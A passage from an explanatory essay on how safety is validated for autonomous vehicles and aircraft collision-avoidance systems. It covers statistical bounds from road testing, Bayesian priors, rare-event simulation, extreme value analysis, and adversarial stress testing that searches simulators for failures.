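The simplest way to get such a limit is to drive the car and count fatal crashes. Suppose the car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). After n miles without a fatal crash, the tester rules out every value of p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest value that remains satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn ≈ 3.0. The upper limit on the rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 3/n fatal crashes per mile.

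*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of human driving. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, although today's robotaxi fleets are much larger.

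A record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a fleet has to record about 96 events, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root and (1.96/0.2)² is about 96. The table applies both of RAND's formulas to three kinds of event.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show a rate no worse | Miles to estimate that rate within 20 per cent |
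|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Test driving can therefore show how often a system has ordinary crashes long before it can show how often it causes deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone and would also need other methods.

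The figure of 275 million miles also applies only if the fleet has no deaths. With one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles, and the tester must have allowed for that death before the test began. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain why a company can't simply keep driving after a failed test. Each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck, so the real error rate rises above the stated 5 per cent.

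The required distance also depends on the confidence level. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed, uses the same rule, but its worked example has a confidence level of only 67 per cent. At that level, the 3 in 3/n becomes 1.1. Raising the confidence level from 67 to 99 per cent roughly quadruples the required distance.

Testing alone cannot, in practice, show that a system meets the most demanding safety targets. Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993. A common target for aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine and 340 years for a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini added that a tester who starts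 with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for some period without failing can give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing.

### What earlier evidence can save

Strigini later co-wrote *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020), which shows how knowledge from before a road test can shorten it. The paper uses Bayesian inference, in which the tester starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as the test miles accumulate. This usually requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, which few engineers could justify. Zhao and colleagues instead ask for a single statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". They then use whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives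 the least favourable answer.

With no deaths on the road, that worst case has a simple form. It puts the stated belief θ exactly on the design goal ε and all the remaining belief just above the limit p that the tester wants to prove. The number of miles for 95 per cent confidence is then

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Here p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of it.

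| Belief before the road test that the goal is met | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | none |

Zhao and colleagues report the first and third of these distances; the other two follow from their formula. The last row shows how much the required distance depends on the prior. A manufacturer who begins 95 per cent sure that the car meets a much stricter goal is already 95 per cent sure that it meets the looser one, and so need not drive any test miles. An even prior gives almost the same distance as RAND's method, but the two kinds of confidence mean different things. RAND's 95 per cent is how often an unsafe car would fail the test, while the Bayesian figure is how strongly the tester should believe that the car is safe.

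The argument over test miles becomes one about how to justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. That is reasonable for faults the backup can detect. However, a prior of 90 per cent also assumes that the safety argument is sound, so any flaw in that argument can make the prior wrong. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning expert knowledge or experience with earlier vehicles into a prior. They recommend starting from indifference until such a method exists, because small software changes can alter behaviour a great deal.

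Testers can also drive fewer test miles by counting a more common event that leads to the rare one. Suppose an automatic braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and one in 100 of these false brakings causes a rear-end collision. A company that accepts one such collision per 100 million miles can then accept one false braking per million miles, which shortens the failure-free test from 300 million miles to 3 million. The reduction depends on the 1-in-100 ratio, which may differ between an old braking system and a new one.

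### Why more data helps so little

Testing in a simulator costs less per mile and does not endanger the public, but it does not make failures more common. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the chance of a crash for an average American driver at about 1.9 in a million per mile. Nearly all driving data therefore contain almost no information about crashes, and the amount of data engineers need grows steeply as the event gets rarer, a problem they call the curse of rarity.

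Ordinary random simulation, known as Monte Carlo simulation, needs about 1/(p × r²) runs to estimate a probability p with relative error r. If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, estimating its probability with an error of 10 per cent takes about 10 million runs. Sinha and colleagues' race simulations took up to a minute each. At a minute each, 10 million runs would take one processor 19 years.

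The rarity of failures also makes training harder. A neural network learns by estimating which small changes would improve its performance, and uneventful miles add noise to that estimate without adding information. Liu and Feng compare an estimate that uses all the data with one that uses only the critical moments. If those moments make up one millionth of the data, discarding the rest reduces the estimate's variance by a factor of at least a million, provided both kinds of moment are equally noisy. The hard part is deciding which moments are critical. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs examples in which a car recovered from a dangerous situation.

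Traffic has a second difficulty, the curse of dimensionality. A street scene has many variables, including every road user's position and speed, the weather and the light, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially as variables are added. Liu and Feng argue that rarity and high dimensionality make each other worse. Methods for simulating rare events tend to break down when there are many variables, and the deep learning methods that can handle many variables need plenty of examples.

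### Steering the simulation towards failure

Rare-event simulation tackles the curse of rarity by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it. The oldest form is importance sampling. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q that contains many dangerous ones, instead of from the distribution p₀ that describes real traffic. Each scenario x gets a weight

w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x)

which is how much more or less often it would happen in real traffic than in the test. To estimate the failure probability, the tester adds up the weights of the runs that failed and divides by the total number of runs.

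Suppose a driver runs the red light in 1 of every 10,000 crossings that a delivery robot makes, and hits the robot in a fifth of those cases. The true collision rate is 2 in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, a tester would expect one red-light runner and would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no collision.

Now the tester makes the driver run the light in half of all runs. Ten thousand runs produce about 5,000 red-light runners and 1,000 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. The statistical error is about 3 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need around 55 million runs to get an error that small.

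This works because the tester knew where the danger was. Suppose the robot also fails when an unlit cyclist crosses at night, and that such a cyclist appears in 1 of 1,000 real crossings but only 1 in a million runs of the steered simulation. A failure with the cyclist would have a weight of 1,000, but a test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain none. The estimate would be much too low, and its margin of error would still look small. In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) call importance sampling and most similar schemes double-edged swords because a badly tuned scheme can perform very poorly.

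As a partial defence, DNV recommends drawing some of the test scenarios from ordinary traffic. If half of them come from p₀, no weight can exceed 2, and a 10,000-run test will include about five unlit cyclists. This makes the test somewhat less efficient but protects against a bad guess about where failures lie.

Subset simulation needs less advance knowledge. It reaches the rare event F through a series of less rare ones, each of which contains the next:

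P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂|F₁) × … × P(F|Fₘ₋₁)

Suppose a passing car comes within 2 metres of the robot in a tenth of simulated runs. The tester keeps those runs, makes small random changes to them, and discards any change that takes the car back outside 2 metres. Perhaps a tenth of the new runs come within 1 metre, and the tester repeats the process with those. If each step has a probability of one tenth and the fifth ends in a collision, the collision probability is 1 in 100,000. At a thousand runs per step, this method takes 5,000 runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need 100,000 on average to produce one collision.

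The tester still has to choose the intermediate steps, and the method assumes that a series of increasingly near misses leads to the failure. Sinha and colleagues tried a method of this kind on a simple control problem in which the failures occupied a thin, twisted region of the possible starting conditions. Its relative mean-square error was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for ordinary simulation.

### What the methods have achieved

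In one of the best-known demonstrations of rare-event simulation on autonomous vehicles, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) simulated six vehicles on about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. One was the car under test, and the other five imitated human drivers using neural networks trained on videos of real traffic on that road. The cross-entropy method searched in stages for a sampling distribution that would make dangerous runs more common, each time shifting towards the most dangerous runs found so far. In the final distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the test car, and the speed of those behind it was 20 per cent higher.

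The steered simulation produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, but the gain in precision was sometimes smaller. For one of the rarest events in the study, 100,000 ordinary runs gave an estimate of 20 in a million with a standard error of 14 in a million. The same number of steered runs gave about the same estimate with a standard error of 9 in a million. This improvement is useful but modest, since ordinary simulation could match it with about two and a half times as many runs.

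Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2020, was a considerable improvement. Like subset simulation, it moves from ordinary conditions to failures in gradual steps, but it replaces the hard thresholds with smooth ones so that it can use the slope of the safety measure to guide the search. A neural network also reshapes the space of scenarios at each step so that the distributions at neighbouring steps overlap more.

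One test of neural bridge sampling compared two designs for a rocket that lands upright on a pad 15 metres in radius, with 100 variables describing the gusts of wind on the way down. The target was a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. The true rates, established by fifty million ordinary simulation runs, were 2.3 in 100,000 for the first rocket and 24 in 100,000 for the second. With no more than 100,000 simulator calls, neural bridge sampling could show that both rockets missed the target, while ordinary simulation could show this only for the second. For the first rocket, neural bridge sampling also had a mean-square error about a hundred times smaller. Its advantage grows as failures become rarer, because the computation needed rises in proportion to 1/p for ordinary simulation but only with the square of log p for neural bridge sampling, where p is the probability of failure.

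*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains. The team trained the surrounding vehicles to manoeuvre dangerously when this would reveal most about the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's automated vehicle test centre, the training data left out long stretches of uneventful driving and kept the moments that demand action. This applies Liu and Feng's remedy for the curse of rarity. The team then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. Evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than under natural driving conditions.

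Feng and colleagues describe the acceleration as "without loss of unbiasedness", meaning that the weighted estimate is, on average, the same as ordinary testing would give. Ordinary testing here means driving among simulated vehicles that follow a model of natural traffic, and the weights cannot correct errors in that model.

More recent work has concentrated on what testers can claim from a limited number of runs. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) begin with a set of starting conditions classified as safe using a simplified model, such as the speeds and distances from which a car can always brake in time. They then look for failures inside that set using a more detailed simulator. They fit a statistical model to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, and use importance sampling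 to concentrate the runs there. A new inequality then converts the weighted results into an upper limit on the failure probability at a stated confidence level, for example 99.9 per cent. In tests with adaptive cruise control, this limit tightened faster than with ordinary simulation.

This method checks a simplified design model against a better one, which is much of what an architect needs. The better one is still a model, and DNV's article states that the guarantee depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions.

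### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory takes the data from real roads instead. A fleet that has never had a serious crash will still have had many close calls, and the theory estimates how often a closer call would have become a crash. It rests on a mathematical result. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto family. If y is the excess over the threshold, the chance that an exceedance is larger than y is

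(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly the tail falls off. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means the quantity has an upper limit.

Suppose a robotaxi company measures how hard its cars would have to brake to avoid a collision. Once every 1,000 miles the figure exceeds 4 metres per second squared, and the typical excess is σ = 0.5. The tyres can deliver 8, so a crash corresponds to an excess of 4. The answer depends heavily on the shape:

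| Shape ξ | Chance that an exceedance becomes a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none | no crash possible |
| −0.1 | 1 in 9.8 million | 9.8 billion |
| 0 | 1 in 2,981 | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 357 | 357,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 119 | 119,000 |

After half a million miles the company would have about 500 exceedances. If the true shape were zero, the standard error of the usual estimate would be about 0.045, so the company could not exclude values between about −0.09 and 0.09. Errors in the fitted scale partly offset errors in the shape, but by a rough calculation the combined error would still leave the crash rate uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. That is imprecise by the standards of most engineering measurements, but impressive after half a million miles, when the company could use the 3/n rule only to exclude rates above one crash in about 170,000 miles.

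The method has done fairly well on real driving data. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others that predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than the standard test. However, the predictions varied a good deal with the measure of closeness, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. Betschinske and colleagues still count extreme value analysis among the approaches that most deserve further research, partly because engineers can learn about the system from close calls even if the predicted collision rate is wrong.

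This kind of extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for late braking, where a slightly later reaction turns a near miss into a crash. It is less plausible for the robots that drove through glass in Chicago. A robot that does not detect the pane does not brake, swerve or record a close call, so a log of its near misses would look normal until the crash.

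### What industry makes of these methods

By 2026 carmakers were using some of these techniques in their own tests. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 research papers on testing to 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. One paper combined subset simulation with a method for generating steadily more dangerous traffic. The practitioners said that they already used similar techniques, and that the main limitation was the number of variables needed to describe a scenario. They said that even simple cases have many, and that published studies often leave unclear which ones they cover.

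They also had doubts about realism. Before seeing the papers, a smaller group had rated open questions about testing from one to five. The question of how to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality scored 4.2, close to the highest score of 4.4. Only five people voted, all at one company, so the result is weak evidence about the industry, but it matches what the methods' inventors say about their own work.

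Kodiak, an American developer of driverless trucks, bases its safety case on a numerical estimate of risk. According to Smith, in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, the company multiplies how often a truck meets each kind of situation by the chance of a collision in it, then accounts for how severe the collision would be. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment. Kodiak also runs an adversarial search for failures and adds what it finds to the calculation. Smith says that the company counts missing evidence against the truck, and rightly so. However, the article gives no collision rates or margins of error, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

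In a Continental-funded review, Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce road testing, including Bayesian statistics, extreme value analysis and simulation. They concluded that none was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that no available method could replace road testing entirely. Replaying recorded drives through new software comes close, because it can spare a company from repeating its test drives after every software change. But if the company changes or moves a sensor, the old recordings no longer match what the car's sensors would record.

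### Whether the simulated world has the right tails

All the simulation methods estimate a failure probability under p₀, the model of ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the result is only meaningful if engineers can estimate p₀, and Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could make people overconfident. In the red-light example, if drivers run the light once in 1,000 crossings rather than the modelled once in 10,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. The 3 per cent margin of error would not reflect this error, because it covers only the randomness of the runs.

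Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, note that few traffic simulators tuned to real driving data produce collision rates of even the right order of magnitude. As with the drone landings, most of the data come from ordinary behaviour and contain little information about the tail.

They gathered recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China, including German motorways, American intersections and data that Waymo had released. A neural network predicted each vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, along with a standard deviation for the prediction. Chen and colleagues then measured how far the real acceleration missed the prediction, in units of that standard deviation. They found that the chance of a miss larger than s follows

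(1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a sets the scale and k, which is negative, sets how heavy the tail is. They call this a shifted power law. On average across the datasets, misses of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a normal curve predicted. The shifted power law came within about 12 per cent.

They then ran a traffic simulation with each curve. With the normal curve, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash, although real drivers would have had about 70. With the shifted power law, the simulated drivers crashed 3.1 times per million miles, against a real rate of about 2. Simulated automated vehicles crashed 1.3 times per million miles, against a real rate of 0.6 to 1.

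The normal curve clearly fails, but the shape of its tail may not be the only reason. Whatever its distribution, a quantity can be more than five standard deviations from its average at most 4 per cent of the time. Yet for MicroSimACC, a dataset of American cruise-control recordings, the published values of a and k imply that 21 per cent of misses were that large. The neural network must have predicted too small a standard deviation for this dataset, and a normal curve with too little spread would fail to predict crashes even if driving behaviour had thin tails. Most of the data probably does have heavy tails, since two other heavy-tailed curves also fitted better than the normal one, but the factor of 71,000 exaggerates their effect.

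The success of the shifted power law is less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues report that its simulated crash rate for human drivers does not differ significantly from the real one. Their test statistic implies that the simulated rate comes from only a handful of crashes. With so few, a simulator with twice the real crash rate could easily pass the test. The study also counted crashes of every severity, so it does not establish that the simulator would reproduce the rate of fatal crashes.

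Defenders of measurement can reply that the study supports them, because Chen and colleagues found the fault by comparing simulated crash rates with real ones, and then reduced it by changing the model. An earlier simulator had reached realistic rates by scaling down its raw collision predictions, which is cruder but also uses real data to correct the simulation. With importance sampling, some corrections require no new simulation runs. If a traffic survey shows that drivers run the red light once in 1,000 crossings, the tester changes the weight of each collision from 0.0002 to 0.002 and recalculates the estimate.

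This is a good answer where real events are common enough to check the simulator against. Crashes are common enough overall, but fatal ones are too rare, and a simulator that matches the overall crash rate may still get the share of fatal crashes wrong. Reweighting also works only on events that the simulator can produce. If the simulated sensors always detect glass, collisions with undetected glass never occur, and reweighting cannot add them.

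Simulations compare the failure rates of two designs more reliably than they estimate either rate alone, because both designs are tested in the same simulated world and some of its errors affect them equally. These errors do not cancel completely if the designs fail in different circumstances, as the two racing drivers did. The second rocket's failure rate was about ten times that of the first, so only a large error in the wind model would reverse their order. The racing drivers' failure rates differed by less than a factor of three, so a moderate error in the mix of simulated tracks might change which one looked safer.

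## The view that failures should be searched for: automated stress testing

Automated stress testing searches a simulator for conditions that make a design fail and records the failures. An architect can use a failure rate to judge that a design is not good enough, but needs more detail to decide what to change. If a rocket fails on 2.3 landings in 100,000, its designers cannot work out from that figure which gusts cause the failures. With a recording of one failed landing, they can replay it, find the moment when the controller went wrong, change the controller and run the same gusts again.

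Showing that a failure is possible also requires fewer assumptions than estimating how often failures occur. An estimated collision rate depends on how often the simulator assumes drivers run red lights. A single simulated collision shows that the design can fail when a driver runs a red light, provided that the simulator models the physics and the vehicle's software correctly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property as a statement that a particular bad event will not occur, so a single counterexample refutes it.

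### Falsification

Engineers call the search for such counterexamples falsification. They start by writing the safety requirement as a formula. For two aircraft, with h as the horizontal distance between them in feet and v as the vertical distance, Corso and colleagues give this example:

always not (h < 500 and v < 100)

The formula only sorts flights into safe and unsafe. To guide a search, engineers also need a score, called robustness, for how close a flight came to breaking the rule. Here the score at any moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100, and the score for the whole flight is its lowest score at any moment. A negative score means that the aircraft broke the rule.

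| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Score at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 900 feet | 40 feet | 400 |
| 520 feet | 90 feet | 20 |
| 450 feet | 80 feet | −20 |

An optimiser then chooses a set of disturbances, such as winds or pilots' manoeuvres, runs the simulator, and repeatedly adjusts the disturbances to try to bring the score below zero. This method doesn't require information about how the aircraft's software works. Formal verification uses that information and can prove that no failure exists, but it is difficult to apply to large systems.

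The scoring can mislead the optimiser. In the first row of the table, the vertical distance could shrink from 40 feet to zero without changing the score, because the horizontal distance dominates it. Engineers can rescale the variables if they know their ranges, or score each one separately and use an algorithm to choose which to pursue. The technique is still developing, and Khandait (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026*, reports on a recurring competition in which teams look for inputs that falsify requirements of this kind.

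Plain falsification searches for any failure, including crashes no design could avoid, such as one where an oncoming driver swerves into the car's lane at the last moment. Designers learn more from failures that are likely to happen.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure. They treat the test as a Markov decision process, but the decisions belong to an adversary that controls the surroundings instead of to the vehicle. At each step the adversary picks a disturbance x, such as a gust, a pedestrian's change of speed or a sensor error. The simulator works out how the vehicle responds, and the adversary picks again. A learning algorithm repeats the test many times and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. The reward has three parts:

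| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | a fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | minus the distance by which the vehicle escaped |
| Every earlier step | log p(x), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The penalty for a miss leads the search towards closer and closer misses. Once it has found a failure, only the third part can still improve. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the one whose disturbances are jointly most probable. For example, a crash that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 loses 6.9 points. A crash that needs three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 20, has a probability of 1 in 8,000 and loses 9.0 points, so the first crash has the higher total.

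Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for searching for the most likely failure. It reveals a weakness that engineers can fix, and its probability is an upper limit on the probability of any other single path to failure. But many unlikely paths can add up to a much higher chance of a crash, as with the long tail of rare street events. The search may also settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, and then it does not give a limit even for single paths.

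### A pedestrian crossing with faulty sensors

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the adversary set two numbers for each pedestrian's acceleration, along and across the road, and four for the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Under the disturbance model's assumptions, pedestrians hold their course on average and sensor errors average zero.

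In place of log p(x), each step scored −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen disturbance lies from the average, relative to its normal variation. A run without a crash scored −10,000, less another 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Three invented runs show how the search would rank them:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual happens, and the car ends 3 metres from the pedestrian | −13,000 |
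| The pedestrian moves very oddly (M = 4) for 20 steps and the car hits them | −32 |
| The pedestrian walks normally, the sensors err moderately (M = 2) in 5 steps, and the car hits them | −5.5 |

The best real result scored −1.7, which means a pedestrian could be hit while doing almost nothing unusual. The pedestrian started 4 metres from the middle of the near lane and walked towards it at 1.4 metres per second, reaching it after 2.9 seconds. If the car starts 35 metres away, as in Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer's version of the crossing, it needs 3.1 seconds to get there at full speed. The car had little time to brake because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The remedy was to make the software take account of people on the pavement as well.

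Koren and colleagues deliberately used a simple driving program and already knew about this flaw, so the result demonstrates the method rather than revealing a new problem. It also shows how far a search can fall short of the most likely failure. They ran two learning algorithms on the same crossing. The most likely crash found by the older one, Monte Carlo tree search, scored −38, so a team using only that algorithm would have thought a crash much less likely.

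### The search for near collisions in the air

The first large use of adaptive stress testing was on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the older TCAS. Lee and colleagues received prototypes as compiled software whose internal state they could not see, so they had the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the team could replay any failure exactly.

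They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near collisions in 18, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued its instructions but before the pilots reacted, so the pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. Ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time.

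With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches ended in a near collision. The most important of these exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to settle who climbs and who descends, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others fly around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so none gained any vertical separation. The development team already knew this could happen. The search found the problem without help, which is good evidence for the method, though weaker than a new find would have been.

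The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the team chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then searched for ways to cause failures. A separate evaluation of a later prototype randomly simulated about 6 million encounters and estimated 1.7 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other succeeded. The search used 2,700 starting situations. In 10 of them, it found a near collision that happened only with ACAS X, and in 22, one that happened only with TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it was deliberately designed to warn pilots later than TCAS does, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Earlier warnings would prevent those near collisions but bring back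 some of the needless alerts. Even after the search finds a failure, a designer needs to know how often such encounters happen to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

### Learned traffic and generated scenes

The search can favour likely disturbances only if the disturbance model is right. Unlike real pedestrians, the simulated ones held their course on average whether or not a car was coming. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) replaced part of the hand-written model with a learned one. They ran the car's perception software in a simulator, recorded how its output differed from the simulated scene, and trained a neural network to predict the distribution of those errors in each situation. The network can learn, for instance, that a camera locates distant objects less accurately than near ones.

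More recent work uses learned models of traffic. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into realistic paths for all the vehicles in a scene. At each step, the method pushes the paths towards a collision and adds a penalty for the push. The total penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversarial and ordinary traffic, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A setting λ determines how much the penalty counts, so the vehicles drive almost normally when λ is high and can become reckless when it is low.

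The method manipulates only a few vehicles, chosen because they repeatedly come close to colliding with others. A small language model rejects unsuitable candidates, such as parked cars that block nobody. The chosen vehicles can act in a chain, so that a distant car disturbs a nearer one and only the nearer one threatens the car under test. The method found 9.01 per cent more collisions than the strongest rival methods on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, and up to 21.43 per cent more on another, nuPlan. Guo and colleagues then used the collisions to retrain the driving software, which made it more robust. The increase in collisions found is moderate and does not necessarily mean more kinds of failure.

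Human drivers' accidents are another source of scenarios. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, point out that records of these accidents keep accumulating, while crashes of autonomous vehicles are scarce. They train one network on crash data alone, to learn what dangerous situations look like, and another on normal driving. The simulated vehicles drive normally until the program detects a risk. It then adjusts the second network's predictions to steer a nearby vehicle into a situation like those in the crash data. This makes both the accident and the events leading up to it plausible. However, human crashes reflect human weaknesses such as inattention, and few drivers fail in the way a robot does when it doesn't detect glass.

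Other systems generate the images a car's cameras would record. Song and colleagues describe two of them in their review with practitioners at a carmaker. Driving in Corner Case lets the car drive through ordinary traffic, then selects dangerous but plausible paths for the other vehicles and renders the scene as realistic images. SafeMVDrive picks the most dangerous vehicle in a scene, plans a collision or near miss for it, and produces matching video from several cameras. The practitioners found both interesting but worried about their complexity, and thought SafeMVDrive would take considerable engineering effort to fit into their existing tools.

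### Irrelevant and repeated failures

Many of the crashes a search finds are useless to a designer. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, searched for 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it, which no change to the car could have prevented.

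One of their remedies was to count a crash only if the car had first broken formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In a test with one pedestrian, the standard search mostly found crashes that were not the car's fault. In most of the crashes found with this change, the car behaved improperly more than a quarter of the time. In one of them, sensor errors caused the car to keep driving as a pedestrian walked out in front of it, a failure that engineers can work on.

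Fault is an imperfect way to filter failures, because a car can follow the rules and still hit someone a better driver would have avoided. CCTest, a method that Song and colleagues also reviewed, instead looks for the hardest situations a vehicle could still handle, given its braking distance and acceleration. The practitioners rated it highly because differences between software versions show up most clearly near that limit.

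Searches also tend to find the same failure again and again. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) names this as the main drawback of falsification. Corso and colleagues countered it with an extra reward for crashes whose paths differ from those already found, measured by the average distance between corresponding stretches of the two paths. On the same crossing with two cars, the results were:

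| Type of failure | Standard reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

This is a clear improvement, but path shapes and causes do not always match one to one. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, observe that one collision may come from recognising another vehicle too late and another from accelerating too confidently, although the search receives the same reward for both. They add that a search may exploit loopholes in the simulator, producing crashes that provide no information about the driving software. They therefore examine the software before generating new tests, recording which parts of the image influenced its decisions, how uncertain those decisions were and how steadily it steered. They then build scenarios around the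 weakness they find. This requires access to the software's internals, which the ACAS X testers did not have.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

In 82 of the 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues accept that, in each case, either none was possible from that starting position or the algorithm missed one. More searching can increase confidence, but the method has no equivalent of the 3/n rule for test miles, because it does not sample flights in proportion to how often they occur. Testers who want a failure rate have to add the weighting used in rare-event simulation.

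Developers often report coverage instead, which is the share of possible conditions that they have tested. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports "100% parameter space coverage" from more than 1,000 simulated scenarios. The scenarios varied the car's speed (7 values), the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed (5), the angle of approach (8), the distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). Full coverage meant that each value had appeared at least once, which nine well-chosen scenarios could achieve. The values can be combined in 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 ways, and 1,000 different scenarios would cover about 7 per cent of them. The paper also reports testing 87 per cent of the combinations that Chandra Shekar and Arab had identified as critical, which is a more informative figure.

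Research has paid much less attention to completeness than to finding failures. The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues rated no question higher than how to argue that testing is complete for driving software built as a single neural network. Of the 17 relevant papers in the review, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and one was about completeness.

### Events for which the model has no variable

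Even a perfect search can find only the failures that the variables in its simulator can produce. The adversary at the pedestrian crossing could change people's movements and the errors in the car's measurements of them, but it could not put a dog in the road or make the surface icy. The ACAS X simulator had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. The search found pilots who manoeuvred the wrong way during that delay, but it could not find a pilot who ignored the instruction or an altimeter that gave a false reading. Similarly, a search could reproduce what happened in Los Angeles only if its simulator of the taped-off street corner had a variable for a bystander lifting the tape.

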